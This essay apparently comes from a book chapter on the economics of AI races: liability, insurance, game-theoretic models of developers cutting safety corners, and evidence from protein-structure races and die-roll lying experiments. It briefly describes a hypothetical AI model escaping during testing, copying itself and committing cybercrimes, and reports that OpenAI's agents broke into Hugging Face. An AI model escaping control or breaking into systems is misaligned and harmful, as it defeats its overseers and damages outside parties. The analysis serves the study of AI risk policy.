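Everyday faults in AI products are fairly easy to see. Anyone can check how often different models make things up, and reviewers complain publicly about unreliable code. Rare faults are much harder to detect. Airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane, and AI models are even harder to inspect. Customers could wait for accidents and then switch, but this is a poor plan if the first accident is catastrophic. Developers may not know about the faults either, and a developer that wrongly believes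 its model is safe has no reason to spend more on testing, however much it would lose in an accident.

Someone must also trace the harm to the company, which the California farmers could not do. Some damage from AI is similarly hard to trace to one company. If people stop trusting what they read online, no single developer is responsible. When the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident, that company bears only part of the loss in reputation.

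A shared reputation can still make companies careful. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American plant operators realized that they were "hostages of each other," as Trout recounts. They founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer now uses its findings to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the operators founded the institute only after a serious accident, and federal regulators could revoke the license of any operator that ignored it. The shared reputation also gave the operators a reason to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, such information about both companies started to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle.

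### Too much safety research, or too little

Trout argues that competition can lead companies to do too much or too little safety research, depending mainly on who an accident would harm.

When unsafe products would harm the customers themselves, companies may spend more on safety than the improvement is worth to society. If two products are close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can win a lot of customers from a competitor. The company counts those sales as a gain, even though they have only moved from one company to another. If the products are very different, companies may spend too little because there are fewer customers to win. They may also spend too little if customers can't tell which product is safer, or if the research costs a lot up front and each company has only a small share of the market from which to earn the money back.

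When an accident would hurt outsiders, customers have less reason to switch to a rival, and a firm's main incentive to be careful is the fear of having to pay damages. Competition is then more likely to lead firms to do too little safety research, particularly if it is expensive, rivals can copy the results or other research pays better. Trout thinks this describes research on AI catastrophes. In one example, a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Preventing such an accident would do little to attract customers. Hugging Face was such an outsider when OpenAI's agents broke into it.

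Safety methods are easy to copy, which is a problem for the race to the top. Anthropic wants its rivals to copy its methods, but once they do, the methods no longer give it an advantage. It can expect to profit from this research only while it is ahead, or if customers continue to trust it more. A developer that fears its rivals' accidents as well as its own has another reason to pay for the research, though the benefit isn't reflected in its sales.

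The evidence for Trout's argument is thin. Studies of pollution have had mixed results on whether companies with fewer competitors spend more on controlling it. In a survey of machine learning experts, about 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority. When the question listed everyday problems, such as biased decisions, as examples of safety research, that share stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more." Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on how people responded to a change in wording, and the survey didn't measure what companies spend.

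### Harm too large to pay for

Even if a court traces an accident to a company, the company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell published a well-known analysis of it in 1986. Suppose a company has $1 billion and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $30 million would reduce the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point, preventing $100 million of harm on average, so it is well worth taking. But the company could never pay more than $1 billion, so the precaution would save it only $10 million and it doesn't take it, although a company with $10 billion would.

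Young firms have this problem most often because they own little. Much of what an AI start-up has is its code and its staff, and the staff can leave. Catastrophes create the problem for large companies too.

In 2025 Trout asked which AI companies could survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure against commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after an accident. Trout had expected companies' inability to pay such a bill to be the industry's main problem, but concluded that it was not. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. By early December 2026, $20 billion was a little over 1 percent of its value, so it now has good reason to guard against an accident of that size. But if an accident did $1 trillion of damage, Anthropic's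 shares would collapse just as victims began to claim compensation, so the December share price does not show how much they could recover.

A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits, and the prospect of that loss can make it more careful than its present assets would suggest. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the result depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the company. If that is an accident, the company may take even more care than a richer one would, but if it is running out of money, the company cuts spending on safety to stay in business. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because they are losing money and would lose their investors if they fell behind.

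Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer charges for the expected loss every year, so a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has to start paying for the risk of one. If the insurer can tell which companies are careful and charges them less, companies have a reason to take precautions. Few would buy this insurance voluntarily, because it covers damages that they would never have to pay in full. But insurance can also make a company careless, since someone else bears its losses. Existing policies almost certainly exclude some of the worst cases, such as failures of critical infrastructure.

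The $20 billion limit also means that insurance premiums would do little to slow a race. In the original example, skipping a month of testing gained the developer $3 billion on average and lost other people $10 billion. If premiums covered the whole $10 billion, the developer would do the testing. But if the policy paid out at most $20 billion, skipping the month would raise premiums by only about $200 million, and the developer would still skip it.

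Trout therefore puts more weight on what insurers can do besides setting prices. They can refuse to cover a company, require it to follow a safety code or pay for safety research themselves. An insurer that covers several competitors also has no stake in which of them wins. Trout prefers a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer they jointly own. If developers needed that insurance to operate, they would all have to follow the insurer's safety code.

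## The view that the rules of the contest matter more than the size of the prize

Two developers competing for the same prize may behave very differently depending on what the loser receives, how much each would lose in an accident and how much each knows about the other. In several models of AI races that economists published in 2026, these rules often matter more than the size of the prize.

### A race between two developers

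Two equal developers compete for a prize worth *V*. A developer earns *V* if it wins without causing a disaster, and loses its stake, *K*, if it causes one. A careful developer has a 2 percent risk of disaster, and one that cuts corners has a 10 percent risk. If both behave alike, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it wins 60 percent of the time.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
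|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.49*V* − 0.02*K* | 0.392*V* − 0.02*K* |
| Developer cuts corners | 0.54*V* − 0.10*K* | 0.45*V* − 0.10*K* |

The entries are what the developer can expect on average. If both developers are careful, for example, it has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 98 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so the entry is 0.49*V* minus 2 percent of its stake.

Against a careful rival, cutting corners adds 0.05*V* and costs 0.08*K*, so it pays if *V* is more than 1.6*K*. Against a rival that cuts corners it adds 0.058*V* for the same cost, so it pays if *V* is more than about 1.38*K*. If each developer has $10 billion at stake, there are three possibilities:

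- If the prize is below $13.8 billion, both are careful, whatever they expect of each other.
- If it is between $13.8 billion and $16 billion, each does what it expects the other to do. Both being careful is stable, and so is both cutting corners.
- If it is above $16 billion, both cut corners. This is a dilemma, because each still wins only half the time and both would do better if both were careful.

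A rise in the prize from $13 billion to $17 billion would therefore make two careful developers careless, but a further rise to $1.7 trillion would not change their behavior.

If *K* is zero, as it might nearly be for a new start-up, cutting corners adds 5 or 5.8 percent of *V* and costs nothing. Both developers then cut corners whether the prize is $1 million or $1 trillion, so its size doesn't affect their choice. The size also has no effect if the stake grows in proportion to the prize. For example, if *K* always equals *V*, both developers are careful however large the prize is.

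Changing the rules of the contest can make developers careful even when changing the size of the prize can't. Suppose *K* is still zero, but a runner-up that avoids disaster receives half as much as the winner. With a prize of $100 billion and a careful rival, a careful developer now expects $73.5 billion and one that cuts corners expects $72 billion. Being careful also brings the higher expected return against a rival that cuts corners, and both results hold for any *V*. The runner-up must receive at least about 42 percent of what the winner does for this to work. A developer without a rival would be careful too, since it would win anyway. Even if the runner-up received nothing, a common rule that made both developers careful would raise what each expects from 0.45*V* to 0.49*V*, so both should welcome it.

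### When the prize cancels out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar cancellation in a race that unfolds over time. Two firms each advance a technology until they decide to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development creates a risk in each period of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk doesn't fall as the leading technology advances. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

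A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the risk of disaster with the percentage by which continuing would raise its profits. Suppose another year would raise them by 10 percent. If the risk of disaster in that year is 8 percent, the firm continues, and if the risk is 12 percent, it stops. It doesn't matter whether the profits are $1 billion or $1 trillion, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both proportional to them.

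A larger market can even end the race sooner. In one example, two firms sell the same product and use better technology to reduce costs. If the highest price any customer would pay rises from five to eight times the initial cost of making a unit, the furthest point the race can reach falls by about four-fifths. At nine times, neither firm develops the technology any further. Firms in a rich market already have high margins, so lower costs add proportionally less to their profits.

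How customers respond to a lead matters much more than the size of the market. In one example, two firms compete, and technology raises the value of a firm's market by 30 percent per period. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per period. If a firm one period ahead would take 73 percent of the market, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, and race more than three times as long. These results don't depend on the overall size of the market.

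These results depend on what a firm loses in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it loses only its profits, so the prize and the stake grow together. In the example with *V* and *K*, a larger prize made developers careless because the stake stayed at $10 billion. A gold rush should therefore matter most for firms that hope to win more than they already own.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of a catastrophe can also cancel out of the decision to deploy. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both players whoever caused it. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same ruin whether or not it deploys first, so the ruin has no effect on its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide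 region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss increases while the players' behavior stays the same.

The catastrophe cancels out only if one player's restraint does not reduce the total risk. Restraint does reduce it in the example with *V* and *K*, where the chance that at least one developer has a disaster is about 4 percent if both are careful and about 12 percent if one cuts corners. A loss that fell on both would therefore give each a reason to be careful.

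Tan also discusses a more hopeful 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that they modeled players who have not yet started to race, whereas players already in a race assume their rival will accelerate. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms are already racing, but a higher hazard makes them stop sooner, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too. The disagreement is largely about how a rival would respond to restraint.

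Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they do, or having the winner share the prize. Liability would prevent reckless deployment entirely only if it equalled the combined loss of both players. No company could pay for global ruin, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a limited disaster or a total one. Sharing the prize avoids this problem because the winner would pay out of its gains.

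### What rivals can see and believe

In *Racing to Ruin*, if two firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, the race always ends once the hazard exceeds the gain from further development. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it and stop too.

If news travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues until then. In one numerical example, racing forever becomes a stable outcome if news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, and racing forever is certain to end in disaster. If news arrives sooner, both firms eventually stop. But each would like the other to stop first, so they go too far by an amount that depends on the delay.

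Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The outcome depends on how quickly news arrives:

- If it takes three periods on average, the firms may stop together or race forever.
- If it takes one period, they always race, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.
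- If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and racing forever is no longer stable.

This little trust is enough here only because the example is so dangerous, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in each period of racing. The example still shows how a monitoring scheme that only partly shortens the delay could do harm.

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can't restart, and nobody makes the technology safer while they wait. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed whenever they like and assumes that safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of safety. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety.

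In this model, firms race when the hazard is low and pace themselves when it is high, and either outcome is stable at levels in between. With the profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and safety advancing half as fast as a racing firm, racing is stable and pacing is not below a hazard of 0.5, and the reverse is true above 1. If safety advances nine-tenths as fast, these limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety and so are willing to wait at lower hazards.

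Whether firms would slow down without government intervention therefore depends on how much they fear for their own profits. A hazard too low to slow them could still be unacceptable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they took society's losses into account.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. At high levels it survives any delay, and at low levels it fails even with a short one.

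### Releasing too early and waiting for someone else

Companies also compete over when to release what they have built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. An unsafe product released now causes harm immediately, which reveals the problem, and the firm withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market when the rival arrives.

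Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns $1 billion per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and releasing an unsafe one costs that firm $4.4 billion. If the firm releases its product immediately, it loses an average of $80 million in the first period. If testing always finds the fault, the two firms together would do best by waiting.

Whether the two firms wait depends on the first-mover advantage. Suppose the two products' risks are moderately correlated and both periods count equally. According to Choi and colleagues' formulas, if the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market, both firms release immediately, and each earns $400 million on average instead of the $440 million it would have earned if both had waited. If the first mover keeps 55 percent, both wait. At 60 percent, each waits if it expects the other to wait and releases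 if it expects the other to release. When both release because of that expectation, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by "fear of missing out."

Multiplying both the profit and the cost of an unsafe release by 1,000 would leave these outcomes unchanged, but making the products more alike would change them. If both firms build on similar methods, their products are more likely to be safe at the same time, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a strong rival when it enters the market.

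Similar products can also discourage early release. If testing is poor and one firm's experience reveals whether the other's product is safe, each firm would like its rival to go first. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may then release early than would maximize their joint profits. This hurts the firms and perhaps their customers, but not necessarily the public. In the model, when an unsafe product would do very great harm to society, the best outcome is usually for neither firm to release early.

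Choi and colleagues also work out how much a monopolist should pay for the harm it causes. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, the firm receives half the benefit, so it should pay for half the harm. It will then release the product at the best time for society. But two firms facing the same liability might still release too early, because each would want to get ahead of the other. They therefore see a case for direct regulation where governments can't reduce first-mover advantages.

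The model fits products whose faults show up quickly. It assumes that an unsafe product always causes harm in its first period and does no more damage after the firm withdraws it. If a fault could stay hidden for years, the rival would learn less from an early release, and the firm might withdraw the product too late.

### More firms and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how the number of firms affects the race. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed and less into safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and doom more likely when it does.

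When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that if a catastrophe occurs, firms are "affected anyway," whether or not they took part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $300 billion, and that the risk is 30 percent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is $70 billion minus $90 billion, a loss of $20 billion. But a firm that lets its rival win expects to lose $90 billion, so it would rather win.

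The same critical market size determines whether more resources make the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. If there are few competitors, firms may also spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of doom, but if there are many, the extra resources make doom more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is the opposite of encouraging new entrants and restricting everyone's computing power.

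In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to support regulation. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, and all may be better off. An industry-wide rule would ease the pressure in the same way. Bueno de Mesquita therefore thinks that companies' calls for regulation need not be public-spirited. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private firms to be more cautious.

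The result about the number of firms is less certain if rich firms already have more resources than they can usefully spend on speed. The model also leaves out testing that improves the product.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of the contest. In the model, three AI companies each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe during this period would destroy what all three stand to gain.

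If the companies race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint gain, each would put in 0.06 percent, the period would last 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6 percent.

Each month of delay gives safety research more time. Gan asks how much one more month must reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger over the whole period, before a company will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly cost of waiting for future gains. For a racing company it is

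*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies and *r* is that monthly cost. The symbol *κ* measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the companies' total expected gains that goes to the winner as a prize. With three companies and Gan's numbers, the answer is about 8.3 percentage points. The cost of waiting supplies 0.25 of these. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, since a company that delays is less likely to win.

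Gan then removes these causes one at a time. If arriving early no longer helped a company win, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the order matters. If each company first has to count all the danger its speed adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average effect of removing the contest across the two orders is to close 65 percent of the gap.

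The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44 percent. The safety externality among the companies then explains more than the contest does.

The size of the prize affects the results in this model because losing companies keep some value of their own. If the prize falls from half of the expected gains to a quarter, research falls to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. Making early arrival half as helpful has the same effect, since the model multiplies *κ* by *π*. If the prize rises to three-quarters of the gains, research reaches its maximum of 95 percent and the probability of catastrophe rises only to 81 percent.

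One company acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If only one of the three adopts the rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. Kokotajlo's suggestion of cutting research to about 10 percent of computing power would lower the probability from 75 to 52 percent in this model if it bound everyone, and to 68 percent if only one company followed it.

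Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model each one gains as much from speed as before and the race doesn't slow down.

Audits might still make companies devote more computing power to safety research. If every company raised that share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75 percent of their computing power. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

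Gan's companies choose their research speed regardless of what their auditors find. If an auditor could hold back a model until it passed, audits would affect speed directly. But the Accord sets no penalties, so a company in a close race would have to accept the delay voluntarily.

### How much Gan's numbers can bear

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and set *κ* to whatever value would make three companies choose that share. Gan attributed to the contest whatever the other causes could not explain, so its large share of the 8.3 points follows mainly from the assumed speed, as Gan acknowledges.

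The 69-month result rests on assumptions. The estimate of how quickly safety research reduces risk comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The companies in Gan's model also place no value on the revenue they earn during the period, and the common rule leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner, so almost the only thing weighing against delay is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. If the rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

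Gan tested many other values. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule still extends it to 84 months and reduces the probability of catastrophe to 4 percent. But if the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* makes companies choose the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so the model should use a higher figure, but nobody knows how much higher.

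A critic can reasonably reject Gan's percentages and still accept part of the argument. If companies care about winning and a month's lead improves their chances, each has a reason to hurry that disappears when all of them slow down together. That reasoning doesn't depend on a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Data are needed to determine how much difference this incentive makes, and Gan's data are one group's judgments about the future.

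### Where the models disagree

In most of the models, adding companies makes a race more dangerous. In Gan's main version, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Gan assumes in that version that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company adds danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams could make a race safer under special conditions.

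*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to think that the second firm to enter a market reduces safety the most. In its market-share example, extended to more firms, a single firm would stop at a hazard of 0.3. Two firms might continue until the hazard reached 0.8, three until about 0.97, and no number of firms would continue beyond 1.3. If this is right, breaking up a monopoly would do much more harm to safety than adding a tenth competitor.

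The models also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown leads rivals to slow down only if the prize is large compared with what losers keep, and otherwise they speed up. With three companies, the threshold is a prize three times the value each company keeps, which is also Gan's main assumption. So a larger prize makes everyone race harder but may also make rivals more willing to follow one company's restraint.

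Extra money matters only in some of the models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can study the effect of a larger budget because the firms in their model must choose how to divide a limited one. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, development has no direct cost, and a firm that receives more money has no reason to change its behavior. Their results therefore do not address whether a funding boom makes companies careless.

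The results on openness seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of information.

| What rivals learn | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| How capable each team is | Armstrong and colleagues: the race usually becomes more dangerous |
| Every research finding, immediately | Gan: companies slow to the pace of a common rule |
| Whether a rival has stopped | Fudenberg and Koh: faster news can help or harm, depending on trust |
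| How capable a rival's unreleased models are | Fudenberg and Koh: firms find it easier to pace themselves |

Gan concludes that if companies share every finding immediately, none can get ahead, so none has a competitive reason to hurry. This is the most surprising result, because many people worry that open publication spreads dangerous abilities. Real companies would publish late and keep some work secret, which would bring back part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without sharing their own.

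None of these models uses evidence about how companies divide their money between speed and safety. They also hold the number of rivals and the first-mover advantage fixed when the prize changes. In a real gold rush, a larger prize attracts new rivals, and investors may reward whichever company is ahead. A larger prize could therefore make a race more dangerous even if its size canceled out of every company's calculations.

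## Evidence on whether larger rewards worsen conduct

In some models of races, multiplying the prize by a thousand changes nothing, while in others a jump in the prize makes careful developers careless. Studies of real people are also mixed. Scientists did worse work on the discoveries that promised them the most credit. But volunteers lied barely more when they could earn more by lying, and people were more likely to return a lost wallet when it held more cash.

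### The race to solve proteins

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole argument that a larger prize attracts more rivals, which leads them to hurry and do worse work. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their prize is credit. The first team to publish a protein's structure gets more citations and recognition than the second, although the second gets some.

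To work out a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and adjusts a model of its atoms until the model fits the resulting pattern. Taking more time at each step improves the result, because the scientist can grow better crystals, which give sharper data, and fit the model more closely.

Hill and Stein start from a model in which two scientists may be working on the same protein and neither can see the other's progress. Leaving aside a discount for delay, a scientist's expected credit is

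*P* × *Q* × *S*

where *P* is the protein's potential, meaning how much attention its structure would attract. *Q* is the quality of the work, which rises with the time spent on it, and *S* is the share of the credit the scientist can expect, given the risk that a rival publishes first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six more months of work would raise *Q* from 0.70 to 0.84 but lower *S* from 0.80 to 0.60. Publishing now is worth 0.56*P* and waiting is worth about 0.50*P*, so the scientist publishes now. If a rival is unlikely and *S* would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92, waiting is worth more. Doubling *P* changes neither decision, because it doubles the value of both choices.

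Potential matters earlier, when scientists decide how much to invest in starting a project. They invest more in important proteins, so more scientists succeed in starting work on them, and each then faces a greater risk of coming second. In this model, a larger prize lowers quality only by attracting rivals.

Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive where most journals require structural biologists to deposit their results. Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They measured four things:

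- For potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the paper in its first three years, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's type, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain about 18 percent of the variation in citations.
- They counted a race when one team had already deposited its structure by the time another team's version of the same protein came out.
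- They measured working time from the day a team exposed its crystal to X-rays to the day it deposited the structure.
- For quality, they combined three technical scores: how fine the detail is, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, an increase of more than 60 percent. Teams finished the high-potential proteins over two months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure is worse than roughly three-quarters of low-potential structures.

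### Haste or difficulty

The gap in quality might exist because the proteins that matter most are harder to solve. Large proteins are harder in general, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for size, the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. Careless scientists might also prefer famous proteins, but when Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, about three-quarters of the gap remained.

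They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins for everyone's use. These groups publish papers on about 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have much less reason to care about being first. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall just as steeply for both kinds of team.

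The estimates in Hill and Stein's regressions give the following differences between high-potential and low-potential proteins.

| Who solved the proteins | Difference in working time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months less | 0.67 standard deviations lower |
| The same lead scientist | 1.5 months less, which could be chance | 0.49 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months more | 0.26 lower |
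| Ordinary laboratories relative to structural-genomics groups | 4.3 months less | 0.39 lower |

On the least important proteins, the two kinds of team did work of similar quality. As the proteins' potential rose, the structural-genomics groups slowed down and the ordinary laboratories sped up. Hill and Stein therefore attribute about 0.4 standard deviations of lost quality to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the structural-genomics groups may also compete a little, in which case racing would explain part of their decline in quality too.

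The working times are less reliable than the quality scores because they leave out the months a team spends growing crystals. The structural-genomics groups also tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins, so the comparison depends on difficulty rising with a protein's importance in the same way for both kinds of team.

Another check compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because of their medical uses. Scientists spent about two months less on the human proteins, and their work was 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. Human proteins are slightly less complex, if anything, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. But scientists might treat human proteins differently for reasons other than competition.

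### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Because archive data can't show what scientists believed about their rivals, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that it would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 72 percent on average, compared with 57 percent among those told that it would appear in a mid-ranking journal.

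In a second question, Hill and Stein told some scientists that a rival was unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second said 11. The second group also planned 3.4 percent fewer quality checks overall, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiments.

The time fell by a third, but the number of planned checks hardly fell. Scientists facing a rival may mostly work harder, which would be good for everyone. Or they may still do every check but less thoroughly, which yes-or-no questions would not detect. They may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check.

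Hill and Stein sent the same questions to researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics and social psychology, and collected 8,237 complete answers in all. In every field, scientists with a likely rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. The link between a project's importance and the expected number of rivals was unusually strong in structural biology, where researchers can see which protein structures are still unsolved. In fields where people disagree about what is worth pursuing, a larger prize should attract fewer direct rivals than it would in structural biology.

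### The price of doing it twice

Poor structures can be too crude to use. According to one published rule of thumb, designing a drug around a protein requires detail of 2.5 angstroms or finer (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures are less detailed than that, and drugs target those structures less often.

Other scientists eventually make up most of the lost quality, but they usually have to start again with new crystals. The first improved version appears after 3.1 years on average. Assuming a price of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Under other assumptions about the price, the estimates range from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

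The lower figures are more convincing because the upper ones count all of the nearly 55,000 repeated structures as a cost of racing, although only about 20,000 improved on the original. The estimate also leaves out what society gained from having the first version sooner. Hill and Stein don't claim to know how much competition would be best for science.

The study has two large gaps as evidence about gold rushes. The scientists were competing for credit, and a company chasing profit may respond differently. The study also measured the quality of protein structures, and a poor structure doesn't injure anyone directly. Rushed work does burden other people, though, since another laboratory usually has to fix it. Hill and Stein mention one case closer to safety. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, a mistake that Hill and Stein think probably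 arose from extreme time pressure.

### Lying for larger sums

The scientists had rivals to worry about, but psychologists and economists can study the effect of a larger reward without competition, using a simple experiment. A volunteer rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. Nobody can prove that any one volunteer lied, but if a group reports far too many sixes, some of its members must have lied.

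*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. Participants were paid according to the results they reported for die rolls, coin tosses and similar draws. If the top payment is $1, honest people would take home 50 cents on average, and people who always lied to get the most money would take home $1. The actual average was about 62 cents, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

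In the studies that Abeler and colleagues compared, the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and the amount made little difference. They scored each group on a scale from 0, what honest people would report, to 1, the most profitable lie. The average score was 0.23. An extra dollar lowered it by 0.005 in comparisons across studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within studies. Over the full $50, those slopes would amount to a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15. The data give no sign that larger sums turn most people into liars, but they are consistent with a modest effect in either direction. Another study, *High stakes*, had a less comforting result, summarized in its subtitle as "a little more cheating, a lot less charity."

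In most of these studies the money came from the researchers, whom volunteers might not think of as victims. But in almost a dozen studies it came from another participant, and people behaved much the same.

Abeler and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why most people resist lying. In one, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see who lied. People exaggerated less than when the draw was private, although the researchers had arranged the payments so that lying could not count against anyone later. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. If so, a large reward should worsen conduct most where outsiders can't tell what somebody did.

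In another experiment, Abeler and colleagues changed people's beliefs about how many others would report the higher-paying result. Those beliefs shifted by more than 20 percentage points, but people's own reports didn't shift with them. This is some evidence against the assumption in Han and colleagues' simulations that bad conduct spreads by imitation. But an honest person in a die experiment loses nothing when others lie, while a careful developer may lose the market to a careless one.

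### Lost wallets

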